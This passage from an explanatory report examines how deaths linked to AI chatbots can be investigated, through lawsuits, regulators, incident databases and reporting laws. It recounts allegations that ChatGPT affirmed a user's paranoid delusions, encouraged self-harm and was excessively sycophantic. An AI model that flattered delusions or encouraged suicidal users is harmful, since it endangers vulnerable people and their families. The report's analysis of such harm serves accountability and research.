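| Complete transcripts | What each side wrote, and when | A living user's chat logs in a stalking case; millions of logs in copyright cases |
| Safety classifier scores | Whether the company's systems detected danger at the time | Nothing yet |
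| Internal tests | How often the model gave dangerous replies, and whether a safer version existed | Nothing yet |
| Launch decisions | Who knew of a risk before release, and why they went ahead | Parts of the OpenAI president's journal, in a copyright case |

Court-ordered disclosure can include personal writing. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered OpenAI to produce portions of its president's journal and 88 million more output logs. A judge in a death case could order a company to produce similar material about the release of a model, but it would be evidence of what executives knew, not of what happened to the person who died.

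### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

In November 2025, three law firms asked the California courts to coordinate eight lawsuits about ChatGPT, which means putting them before a single judge. The cases stay separate and each can have its own trial, but the judge manages the preparation for all of them, and the company's witnesses don't have to testify again in every case.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. By then there were 12 cases, at least seven of them about deaths. Together they are officially called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents opposed it, as did First County Bank, the executor for Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her.

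Murphy stayed all 12 cases until a new judge took over. The lawyers still had to negotiate in good faith over unfinished discovery, but neither side could file a discovery motion, so a family could not ask a judge to overrule OpenAI if it refused a request. OpenAI had already filed a motion for a stay, so coordination gave it the pause it wanted. The Raines, who had sued first, probably had the most to lose by waiting.

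The litigation has grown quickly since then. At the time of a hearing in July 2026 there were about two dozen cases, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. By 1 December there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to Focal News. In the latest ruling to receive public coverage, in August, Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, and warned them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). He does not appear to have ruled on causation, and no trial date has been reported.

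The main legal dispute so far is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. In its filings, OpenAI calls it a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). If the company is right, the families could not claim strict liability, which would let them win without proving that OpenAI was careless, but they could still sue for negligence. Under either theory they have to prove that ChatGPT caused the death, and a ruling on whether it is a product would not settle that.

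Coordination suits evidence about the chatbot better than evidence about each person. The first eight complaints all concern GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, so one set of internal tests could be relevant to all of them. But whether a particular person would otherwise have lived depends on that person's conversations, illness and friends. The lawyers who sought coordination had a reason to play down such differences, and their memorandum attributes each of the five deaths, in the same words, to harms "such as AI-related delusional disorder". That description is odd for Adam Raine, whose parents' published claims do not concern a delusion. The memorandum also gives Joshua Enneking's age as 32 on one page and 26 on another. An investigator should therefore check the individual complaints and the evidence behind them.

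### Who may see Soelberg's conversations

Soelberg posted hours of video of himself scrolling through his chats with ChatGPT. In the chats, ChatGPT told him he was not mentally ill and affirmed his belief that his mother was watching him and had tried to poison him. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over 'paranoid delusions'*, report that the public chats contain no specific conversation about killing himself or his mother. The public chats are good evidence that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, but they don't cover the most important period or subject.

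First County Bank sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025 on behalf of Adams's estate. The bank alleges that OpenAI declined to give it the full chat history. In a public statement that day, OpenAI called the deaths "incredibly heartbreaking" and described improvements to ChatGPT, but did not mention the chats or address the merits of the claims. OpenAI's reasons for withholding the full history are not clear from the public record.

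The missing conversations could help either side. If Soelberg told ChatGPT that he meant to hurt his mother, its reply would be the most important evidence in the case. If he never raised the subject, the bank would have to show that months of ChatGPT agreeing with him had led him to act. ChatGPT may also have urged him to see a doctor. The bank alleges that ChatGPT never suggested a mental health professional, but the bank's lawyers have not seen the full chat history.

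Adams never used ChatGPT, so her estate was asking for another person's conversations. Soelberg's estate has a stronger claim to them because it acts in his place. Even if the US Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations, his estate might be able to consent to their release. Massachusetts's highest court held in 2017 that an estate's representative can consent to the release of a dead person's emails. But Soelberg's estate has its own interests, because chats in which he planned the killing without any encouragement would weaken both estates' cases against OpenAI and might also expose his estate to a claim by Adams's estate.

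Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court later in December. Her complaint alleges that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. It also mentions his 2018 divorce and his alcohol abuse, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Police reports from late 2018 onwards describe drinking and suicide threats and attempts. They show that he was at risk long before GPT-4o existed, but not why he killed his mother in 2025.

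OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit. Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026) summarises the company's argument that the suit duplicated the state litigation and would waste the courts' resources. Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that he found substantial doubt that the state case would resolve the federal one. Whether ChatGPT encouraged paranoia and violence in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's. The company might also have known of one risk and not the other.

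Seeborg was deciding only which court should hear the case, so he weighed no evidence about cause. But his distinction is useful to anyone investigating a murder-suicide. Soelberg might have killed himself because he had just killed his mother. In that case, ChatGPT would have contributed to his death only if it had contributed to hers. If he had already intended to die, the two deaths might have had different causes.

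On the day of Seeborg's ruling, Harold Kahn, a state judge in San Francisco, acted much faster on a request for another person's chats. A woman had sued OpenAI the week before, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Kahn ordered the company to give her lawyers the man's chat logs within four days, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The man was alive, and she said she was in immediate danger. Judges have less reason to hurry when a bereaved family asks for chats, because nobody is in that kind of danger. Still, the order shows that another person's privacy does not always prevent disclosure and that a court can require OpenAI to produce a user's history within days.

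The same complaint shows why a family would want more than the transcript. The woman alleges that OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, and that an employee restored it the next day. If discovery confirmed this, it would establish that an employee had reviewed the account. In a death case, such a record could narrow a general argument about missed warnings to what one employee saw and could have done.

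### What the law means by cause

In a civil case, plaintiffs have to prove cause on the balance of probabilities. Courts usually start by asking whether the person would have died when they did without the defendant's conduct, which is known as the but-for test. California juries decide instead whether the conduct was a "substantial factor", meaning one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it does not have to be the only cause.

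California's substantial-factor test is usually no easier to meet than the but-for test, because the standard jury instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. Judges leave that sentence out when two independent causes were each enough to produce the harm, since neither would count as a cause under the but-for test.

The hypothetical case of Tom, whose chatbot told him to leave his sister in peace, shows how demanding this is. His sister would have to prove that he would probably have survived if the chatbot had urged him to call her. California courts do not compensate families for a lost chance of survival if that chance was already below 50%.

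A claim of defective design requires the family to show that a safer design would have led the model to reply differently, in addition to showing that a different reply would have saved the person. According to National Law Review, chatbots may not fit the usual analysis of defects because no programmer writes a given reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers do not know precisely why a model "chooses certain words over others". But developers can measure how often a model gives a certain kind of reply. If internal tests showed that one version encouraged suicidal users in a tenth of trials and another almost never did, a jury could compare the two designs without knowing why their replies differed.

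Suicide also makes causation harder to prove, because courts have long tended to treat it as an intervening act, a free choice that breaks the causal link between earlier events and the death. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant is not liable for a suicide if the person understood the act and could control the impulse. The defendant can be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse or a mental state in which the person did not realise what they were doing. A defendant who intended to cause serious distress can be liable even if the person remained in control, provided the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

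This rule could lead courts to treat similarly reported deaths differently. The family of a man who died in a severe delusion could argue that he no longer understood or controlled what he was doing. If someone had instead planned a suicide for weeks, the company could argue that the person understood and controlled what they were doing. The distinction is hard to defend as an account of how suicide happens, since a person can plan carefully and still change course when someone intervenes. Judges treat suicide differently when the defendant's job included preventing it, as a psychiatric hospital's does. But in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court found that pastors who counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is more like the pastors, while families could argue that a product that behaves like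 a therapist should meet a higher standard.

Four of the first eight complaints take another approach and rely on the California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. Breaking a safety law can create a presumption of negligence. But it would be hard to show that the encouragement was deliberate. A program can produce encouraging text, but the lawyers would probably have to prove that people at the company acted with intent, and knowing that a model sometimes responds badly falls well short of wanting a user to die.

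In a homicide case, the company can also blame the killer. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, in which OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Whether a crime was foreseeable depends partly on what the company's systems had detected, which is one reason safety scores matter. A score could show that OpenAI had a warning, but the families would still have to prove that acting on it would have prevented the deaths.

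### Which experts a jury may hear

Juries will rely heavily on experts to decide these questions, and a judge can stop an expert from testifying. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a California judge must exclude an opinion that is speculative, rests on material experts cannot reasonably rely on, or is not supported by that material. Federal judges apply Rule 702 and a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert*. The side that calls the expert must show that the testimony probably rests on enough facts and on a reliable method, reliably applied. A psychiatrist's opinion about Soelberg could therefore reach a jury in one of the two cases but not the other.

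The families' lawyers call such challenges "virtually inevitable". Their memorandum says without qualification that chatbots can cause psychosis. An expert who relied on published case reports to say the same would struggle to defend the claim, since even Morrin and colleagues draw no conclusions about cause from the accounts they analysed. Experiments and population studies would help more, but none exist for outcomes this severe.

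Even a good population study might not prove what caused a particular death. In the invented example in which deaths rose from 40 to 50, the chance that any one death was among the extra ones was 1/5. On the same assumptions, that chance exceeds one half only if the conversations more than double the risk. A federal appeal court applied this reasoning in 1995, under California law, when the *Daubert* case returned to it. The plaintiffs blamed a pregnancy drug for birth defects, and the court said that if they relied on population studies alone, those studies had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The invented case-control study of chatbot use produced an odds ratio of exactly 2.0, so it would fall just short of that standard even if there were no confounding.

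Evidence about the individual can make up for weak statistics. An expert might go through the other plausible explanations for a death and explain why each is less likely. This works well for a rash with five known causes but badly for suicide, because most of the explanations can be true at once and the expert rarely has grounds to rule any out.

American courts have nonetheless heard this kind of testimony. In *Jackson v. State* (1989), a Florida appeal court upheld the conviction of a mother for abusing her teenage daughter, who had died by suicide. A psychiatrist who had never met the girl used a psychological autopsy to conclude that her relationship with her mother was a substantial contributing cause of her death. The court let the jury decide how much weight to give his opinion. An expert with a chatbot transcript would have far more evidence, but the method would be no better at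 proving cause.

### What the social media trials show

Social media companies have already faced juries over psychological harm. According to *California cases to watch in 2026*, thousands of claims are divided between Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles and a federal judge in Oakland. Both judges planned bellwether trials, in which a jury decides a few representative cases to help the parties estimate what the others are worth.

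In the first trial in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child, and that this had worsened her depression and led to suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial. Meta, which owns Instagram, blamed her troubled home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Judge Kuhl let experts testify for both sides on whether the platforms can harm young people. She told jurors to consider the design of the apps and not to hold the companies responsible for what other people posted.

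On 25 March 2026, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in causing K.G.M.'s harm. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Both companies said they would appeal.

The verdict shows that a jury can blame a product for psychological harm even when the harm has other serious causes. But jurors gave no reasons, so nobody can tell how they weighed her family life against her use of the apps. The 70% and 30% divide responsibility between the two companies and do not measure how much of her illness the companies caused. She could also tell the jury herself how the apps had affected her, which is impossible in a death case.

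One verdict is also weak evidence of how the next case will end. Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA* describes a dispute over whether the two plaintiffs due to follow K.G.M. should have a single trial. Their lawyer wanted one, but a lawyer for Meta called theirs "fundamentally different cases". Lawyers in the ChatGPT litigation will probably have the same argument. The courts there may avoid the awkward division between design and content, because OpenAI's own model wrote the replies.

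### Settlement and selection

Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in federal court in Florida in October 2024. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbot was a service and that its users had a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech. In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to continue. She treated the app as a product because Garcia's complaint concerned specific design features, and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that its output was speech.

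Lawyers now cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in many chatbot cases. Judge Conway decided only that the law might provide a remedy if the plaintiff's factual allegations were true, which a judge has to assume when ruling on a motion to dismiss. She did not find that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not publish the terms. Whatever the companies had disclosed in discovery stayed out of public view, and no jury considered whether Sewell would have lived if the chatbot had not told him to come home. The settlement may have been the best outcome for the families, because it spared them a trial about their children's lives, but it deprived researchers of what could have been the first account of such a death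 to be tested in court.

The ChatGPT cases could end the same way. The lawyers who sought coordination listed a better chance of settlement among its advantages, and a company facing 50 trials has a strong reason to settle after losing one or two. Any trials that do take place will not involve a representative sample of deaths. Two of the law firms said in November 2025 that they were investigating dozens of other claims, and they will probably file the strongest. When judges let the parties help choose bellwether cases, each side tends to propose the ones it thinks it can win. An investigator could learn a great deal about one death from such a trial, but almost nothing about how often chatbots contribute to deaths.

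### State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission

Governments can demand company records without waiting for a bereaved family to sue. State attorneys general can usually issue subpoenas while they investigate whether a company has deceived consumers. In August 2026, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records, apparently about an incident that July rather than a death. Florida used this power after the university shooting. Its attorney general announced a subpoena in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, and the state sued in June.

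Eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states' main claim is that OpenAI said its products were safe when they were harmful. California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and calling it a public nuisance, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

A state that brings a deception claim generally has to show that the company misled people, but not that the product caused a particular death. This makes the case easier to win. New Mexico won one in March 2026, when a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. But a state could also win against OpenAI without revealing much about how anyone died. The internal tests and executives' emails that came out at such a trial would mainly help show whether the company had evidence that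 its chatbot could do harm.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces national consumer protection law, has similar powers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The commission keeps such material confidential while it investigates, and may close a case without publishing anything. If it acts, it publishes a complaint or a settlement, and companies that settle usually do not admit the allegations.

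The commission can also order companies to supply information for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, asking how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. These studies can lead to a public report, but an earlier one, on social media and video services, took from December 2020 to September 2024. A report on chatbots could compare companies' safeguards and show what the companies measure. It would probably not examine individual deaths, and none of these state or federal inquiries appears to have produced a public finding about one.

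## Incident databases and registers of reported harm

Lawsuits and government inquiries deal with one family or one company at a time. To see whether AI-implicated deaths form a pattern, researchers need reports of them collected in one place. Two public incident databases catalogue reported harms involving AI, and a support group has gathered reports from users and their relatives. None of these projects investigates deaths, so they are most useful for finding cases and suggesting what researchers should test.

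### How the databases record a death

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Contributors send in news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide how to handle each one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) distinguishes a report, which is a single source document, from an incident, which is the editors' short summary of one event. Ten articles about one death should therefore produce one incident with ten reports attached, and if the family later sues, the complaint should be added as an eleventh report.

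An event qualifies if someone alleges harm or near harm and an AI system played an important part in it. To judge the AI's part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. This resembles the but-for test that courts use, but editors have to apply it to published allegations. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that editors do not adjudicate the claims they record, and tell them to write "allegedly" or "reportedly" unless a company has admitted the point or a court or regulator has made a finding.

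The record of Adam Raine's death, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), follows these rules. Editors dated it 11 April 2025, when he died, but created it on 26 August, when his parents sued. Its eight reports include two copies of the same BBC article at different web addresses, OpenAI's statement about the litigation, and a Washington Post story about another family's daughter, so they are not eight independent accounts. The title and description repeatedly use "allegedly", but a researcher who downloaded only the page's labels would miss that caution and see an automatic classification that gives "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause of the risk.

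The OECD's monitor relies far less on people. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how a news service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards groups that seem irrelevant. GPT-4o then sorts the rest into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated events. It also classifies each article separately, and the group takes the most common label. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes the title and summary from three of the articles and decides whether to merge the event with an existing entry. The OECD does not check whether the articles are accurate.

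GPT-4o is also the model that Adam used, so it has been labelling news reports about its own alleged part in his death. The labels show no obvious bias in OpenAI's favour. The bigger problem is that the majority vote counts every article equally, whatever evidence it contains. The OECD's *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) groups more than 30 articles, nearly all about OpenAI's denial in court, though one is about holiday advertising. The software labelled most of them as reports of an incident, often on the grounds that use of ChatGPT "directly led" to the death. It labelled an article by Jiji Press, a Japanese news agency, as background because the article did not establish that ChatGPT had caused anything. That label was better reasoned, but it was outvoted. Four regional Japanese newspapers carried nearly the same headline, probably from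 one agency story, and each counted separately.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later coverage is likely to become a separate event. Adam's death has at least three entries of its own and shares a fourth, the OECD's *Parents Testify to Congress After Teen Suicides Linked to AI Chatbots* (2025), with another teenager's. In August 2025, the summary in the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) attributed the claims to his parents. By April 2026, the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) stated without attribution that ChatGPT had provided "information and encouragement related to self-harm", although no court had ruled on the claims in between.

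A simple count of incidents in the AI Incident Database could miss some deaths, because its editors may list a death as a "variant" of an earlier one if the system, causes and harm are similar. They don't always do this. For example, a 23-year-old Texan's death after conversations with ChatGPT has its own record.

### Why both inherit the biases of the press

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise the AI's part in it, a record has to survive, someone has to disclose it, the database has to pick it up, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The losses multiply. If half of all cases passed each filter (an invented figure), the share that reached the database would be

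(1/2)⁶ = 1/64, or less than 2%.

The cases that reach the databases are also unusual. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to favour sudden, dramatic harm to articulate, English-speaking people with resources. Sophie Rottenberg's death entered the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1190* after her mother, a journalist, wrote about it in The New York Times. Mathias Habib died in Lebanon, but his father has joined a lawsuit in San Francisco. The database's *Chatbot developers* page lists six reports on the death.

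Trends in the number of entries are hard to interpret for the same reason. TIME reports that the AI Incident Database's count rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024 and passed the 2024 total in the first ten months of 2025, partly because media attention grew. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but this share also falls when journalists write more about product launches and share prices, so the decline does not show that AI is becoming safer. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to use incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

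### Separating harm from use

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to do this. An analyst begins with a question in four parts: among these subjects, with this opportunity for harm, how many risk events happen in this period? The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Exposure here means the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, rather than the usual meaning of how many people used a chatbot and how much.

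Their main example concerns conversations between US users and chatbots (the subjects) in which the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). The question is in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them (the risk event), in 2024 and in 2025 (the periods). Because the risk event is a bad reply, the answer cannot show whether more people died.

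The method has four tiers of evidence. At Tier 1, the analyst takes the figure from an authoritative source, such as a register of vehicle crashes. At Tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources. At Tier 3, experts suggest a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst moves to Tier 4 and gives no estimate. Incident databases give only a lower bound on harm.

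For the self-harm question, Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for matching entries.

| Database | Matches in 2024 | Matches in 2025 | Individual cases found on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 2 suicides in 2024; 6 cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2025 |
| OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 1 suicide in 2024; 3 cases, counted as 4 harms, in 2025 |

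A language model also estimated how many harms each entry in the AI Incident Database described. Its total was two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the 2025 total came from two entries that each covered a large group. One was an OpenAI statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other was a survey of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The OpenAI entry does not measure harm well, since a user who shows signs of suicidal thinking may have received a good reply.

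The OECD figures are misleading in a different way. Removing duplicates and general stories by hand eliminates most of the apparent jump from 8 to 77. Some of the increase may also come from a change of method, since the OECD replaced its older classifier with language models in November 2024 and is still relabelling earlier entries. Yet the three remaining cases are too few, because the first eight ChatGPT complaints in California, filed by November 2025, concerned five deaths.

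The study based its main estimate on Tier 2 evidence, starting from OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this rate to every chatbot. They put the number of weekly US users at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, which implies a rise from about 51,000 relevant conversations a week to about 365,000. They also used OpenAI's published test results for its models to estimate that 60% of replies in such conversations were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

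| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 divided by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Conversations with bad replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Harm per conversation | 60% | 33% | 0.56 |

Exposure rose while harm per conversation fell, a combination that Mengesha and colleagues call "Mitigating". They call a trend "Escalating" if both rise, "Concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per conversation rises, and "Receding" if both fall. To allow for error, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. A simulation using these error factors gave a 58.6% chance that the trend was Mitigating, 31.6% that it was Unclassifiable and 9.8% that it was Escalating. These percentages depend on the error factors, which were rough judgements.

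Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium, which seems too high. They applied a rate that OpenAI published in October 2025 to every month of 2024 and 2025, so the growth in exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models on difficult conversations, and they assumed that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. They also had no data for models before GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Even if the classification is right, there were 1.6 million more conversations with bad replies in 2025 than in 2024. They conclude that for a harm this private, researchers need surveys and company data more than incident reports.

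### Reports from users and relatives

A register can collect accounts directly from people instead of relying on press reports. Morrin and colleagues analysed 185 accounts submitted through a form on the website of the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them or someone close to them. Anyone could fill in the form. Between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026, the group received 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand responses. After removing blanks, duplicates and responses with too little detail, the researchers had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Of the second-hand accounts, 40 came from parents, siblings or children and 27 from partners.

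Four second-hand accounts each described a death by suicide. The two raters agreed on what each account said, but nobody verified the deaths. The group had removed names and contact details before sharing the data, so the researchers could not have checked whether the same deaths also appeared in lawsuits or news reports. Anyone who added the four to a list of known cases might count some twice.

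The second-hand accounts are weakest on whether the chatbot encouraged harm and whether the person had an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, both of which matter greatly when investigating a death. The raters found that a chatbot had encouraged harm in 20 of the first-hand accounts but in only one of the second-hand accounts. Relatives may not have read the chats, and their form had no question about this. It also had no question about earlier diagnoses, so only 8.9% of second-hand accounts recorded a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7% of first-hand ones. The form did include a direct question about whether the person had become isolated, which may partly explain why relatives reported isolation so often.

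Because people chose to take part, the accounts cannot show how common any harm is. Four suicides among 185 accounts do not mean that 2% of chatbot users, or even 2% of harmed users, die by suicide. The accounts also cannot show which chatbot is most dangerous. ChatGPT featured in 68.1% of them, but it is also the most widely used chatbot.

In most of the 86 accounts that gave a start date, the reported harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. These changes may have harmed people. But chatbot use was growing anyway, and the form opened in August, when people would have easily remembered harm from the previous few months. Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as "preliminary signal detection", a term from drug safety.

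### How drug regulators find a signal

Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare side effects, so regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, make a similar case for collecting reports on AI, because audits before release may miss harms that appear only in use. Doctors and patients mostly report side effects voluntarily, and drug companies must pass on the reports they receive. Regulators do not know how many side effects go unreported, and often know only roughly how many people took the drug.

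They work around this by comparing the mix of reports for one drug with the mix for all the others. In this invented example, regulators want to know whether Drug A causes liver failure.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other problems | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Liver failure makes up 3% of the reports about Drug A and 0.5% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is one share divided by the other:

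(30 / 1,000) ÷ (500 / 100,000) = 6.

Under one common rule, a ratio of at least 2 counts as a signal if there are three or more reports and a statistical test shows that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The method can still work when many problems go unreported. If doctors reported only half as many problems of every kind, each number in the table would halve and the ratio would still be 6.

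Publicity distorts the ratio much more. Suppose a newspaper links Drug A to liver failure and doctors send in 30 more reports of cases they would otherwise have ignored. The ratio becomes (60 / 1,030) ÷ (500 / 100,000), or about 11.7, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Regulators therefore treat a signal as a reason to investigate. To examine whether antidepressants made young people suicidal, US regulators pooled the results of placebo-controlled trials. About 4% of those who took an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide.

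To do the same calculation for ChatGPT and suicide, a researcher could fill in the top left cell from lawsuits and news reports. The first difficulty is filling in the rest of the top row, because no register collects bad tax advice, lost sleep and deaths together and with similar completeness. Reporters cover suicides but not wrong recipes, so deaths would make up a large share of the reports about almost any chatbot.

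The bottom row needs a comparison that accounts for who uses each product and why. Other chatbots may attract younger or lonelier users, and people use search engines and social media for different purposes. The Human Line Project's form comes closest because it accepts many kinds of harm from any chatbot, but four deaths are too few to compare products. Each report would also need to identify the model, since "ChatGPT" covers many versions that behave differently. Reports of near misses, which aviation collects confidentially from crews, would be especially useful because survivors can describe how a chatbot's replies affected them.

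### Which deaths companies have to report

Companies could fill some of these gaps, because they hold the conversations and know which model produced them. But few laws require companies to report a user's suicide.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Would one user's suicide count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Usually not, because most chatbots are not high-risk systems |
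| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, if the model directly or indirectly led to it |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | No |
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | No, only the number of crisis referrals |
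| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state, from January 2027 | No |

The EU definition of a serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a person's death. But Article 73 has little effect on chatbots because it applies to high-risk systems, which are mainly those used for purposes such as hiring, education or policing. A therapy chatbot could qualify as a medical device, but its maker would then report a death under the rules for medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, originally due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027. An investigator would need to check whether Article 73 applied on the date of the death.

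Article 55 is more relevant. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, probably including those behind ChatGPT, and requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. An accompanying code of practice sets a ten-day limit for reporting a death. But the company first judges whether its model led to the death, so a company that denies this, as OpenAI does in the Raine case, could decide it has nothing to report. Mengesha and colleagues add that EU authorities have no mandate to combine the reports they receive or to publish them, so a report might never reach researchers.

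SB 53 concerns much larger disasters, mainly single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries and deaths that result from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control over a model. A suicide after a chatbot conversation fits none of these categories. Mengesha and colleagues describe the RAISE Act as similarly narrow, and neither law requires the state to publish individual reports.

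SB 243 is the only one of these laws written with suicidal users in mind. Companies will have to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they follow when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. Had the law applied at the time, Adam Raine alone could have added dozens of referrals to OpenAI's total, but the report would not have recorded his death. A high total might mean that many users were in danger or that the company's software was quick to offer a helpline. Even so, the reports could give researchers their first regular public figures from several companies on how often chatbots detect a possible crisis.

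## Aviation accident investigation as a model

None of these databases or reporting laws requires anyone independent of the company to find out why a user died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this routinely after air crashes in the United States, and people who want a similar body for AI often cite it as the model. Much of its procedure could be copied. But the board can be confident about causes largely because it has flight recorders and physics to rely on, and investigators of a death that followed a chatbot conversation would have only a partial equivalent.

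### How the board investigates a crash

An airline must notify the board immediately after an accident. Until investigators arrive, it must preserve the wreckage, the recorders and its own paperwork, and it may move wreckage only for urgent reasons such as freeing trapped people. The duty to keep evidence therefore starts with the accident, but a chatbot company may not learn of a death until a relative's lawyer writes to it.

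For a major crash, the board sends a team of specialists who are on call 24 hours a day. They examine the site, interview witnesses and collect flight logs and maintenance records, as NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes. Meanwhile, technicians at headquarters read the plane's two recorders. One stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and the other stores sound from the cockpit.

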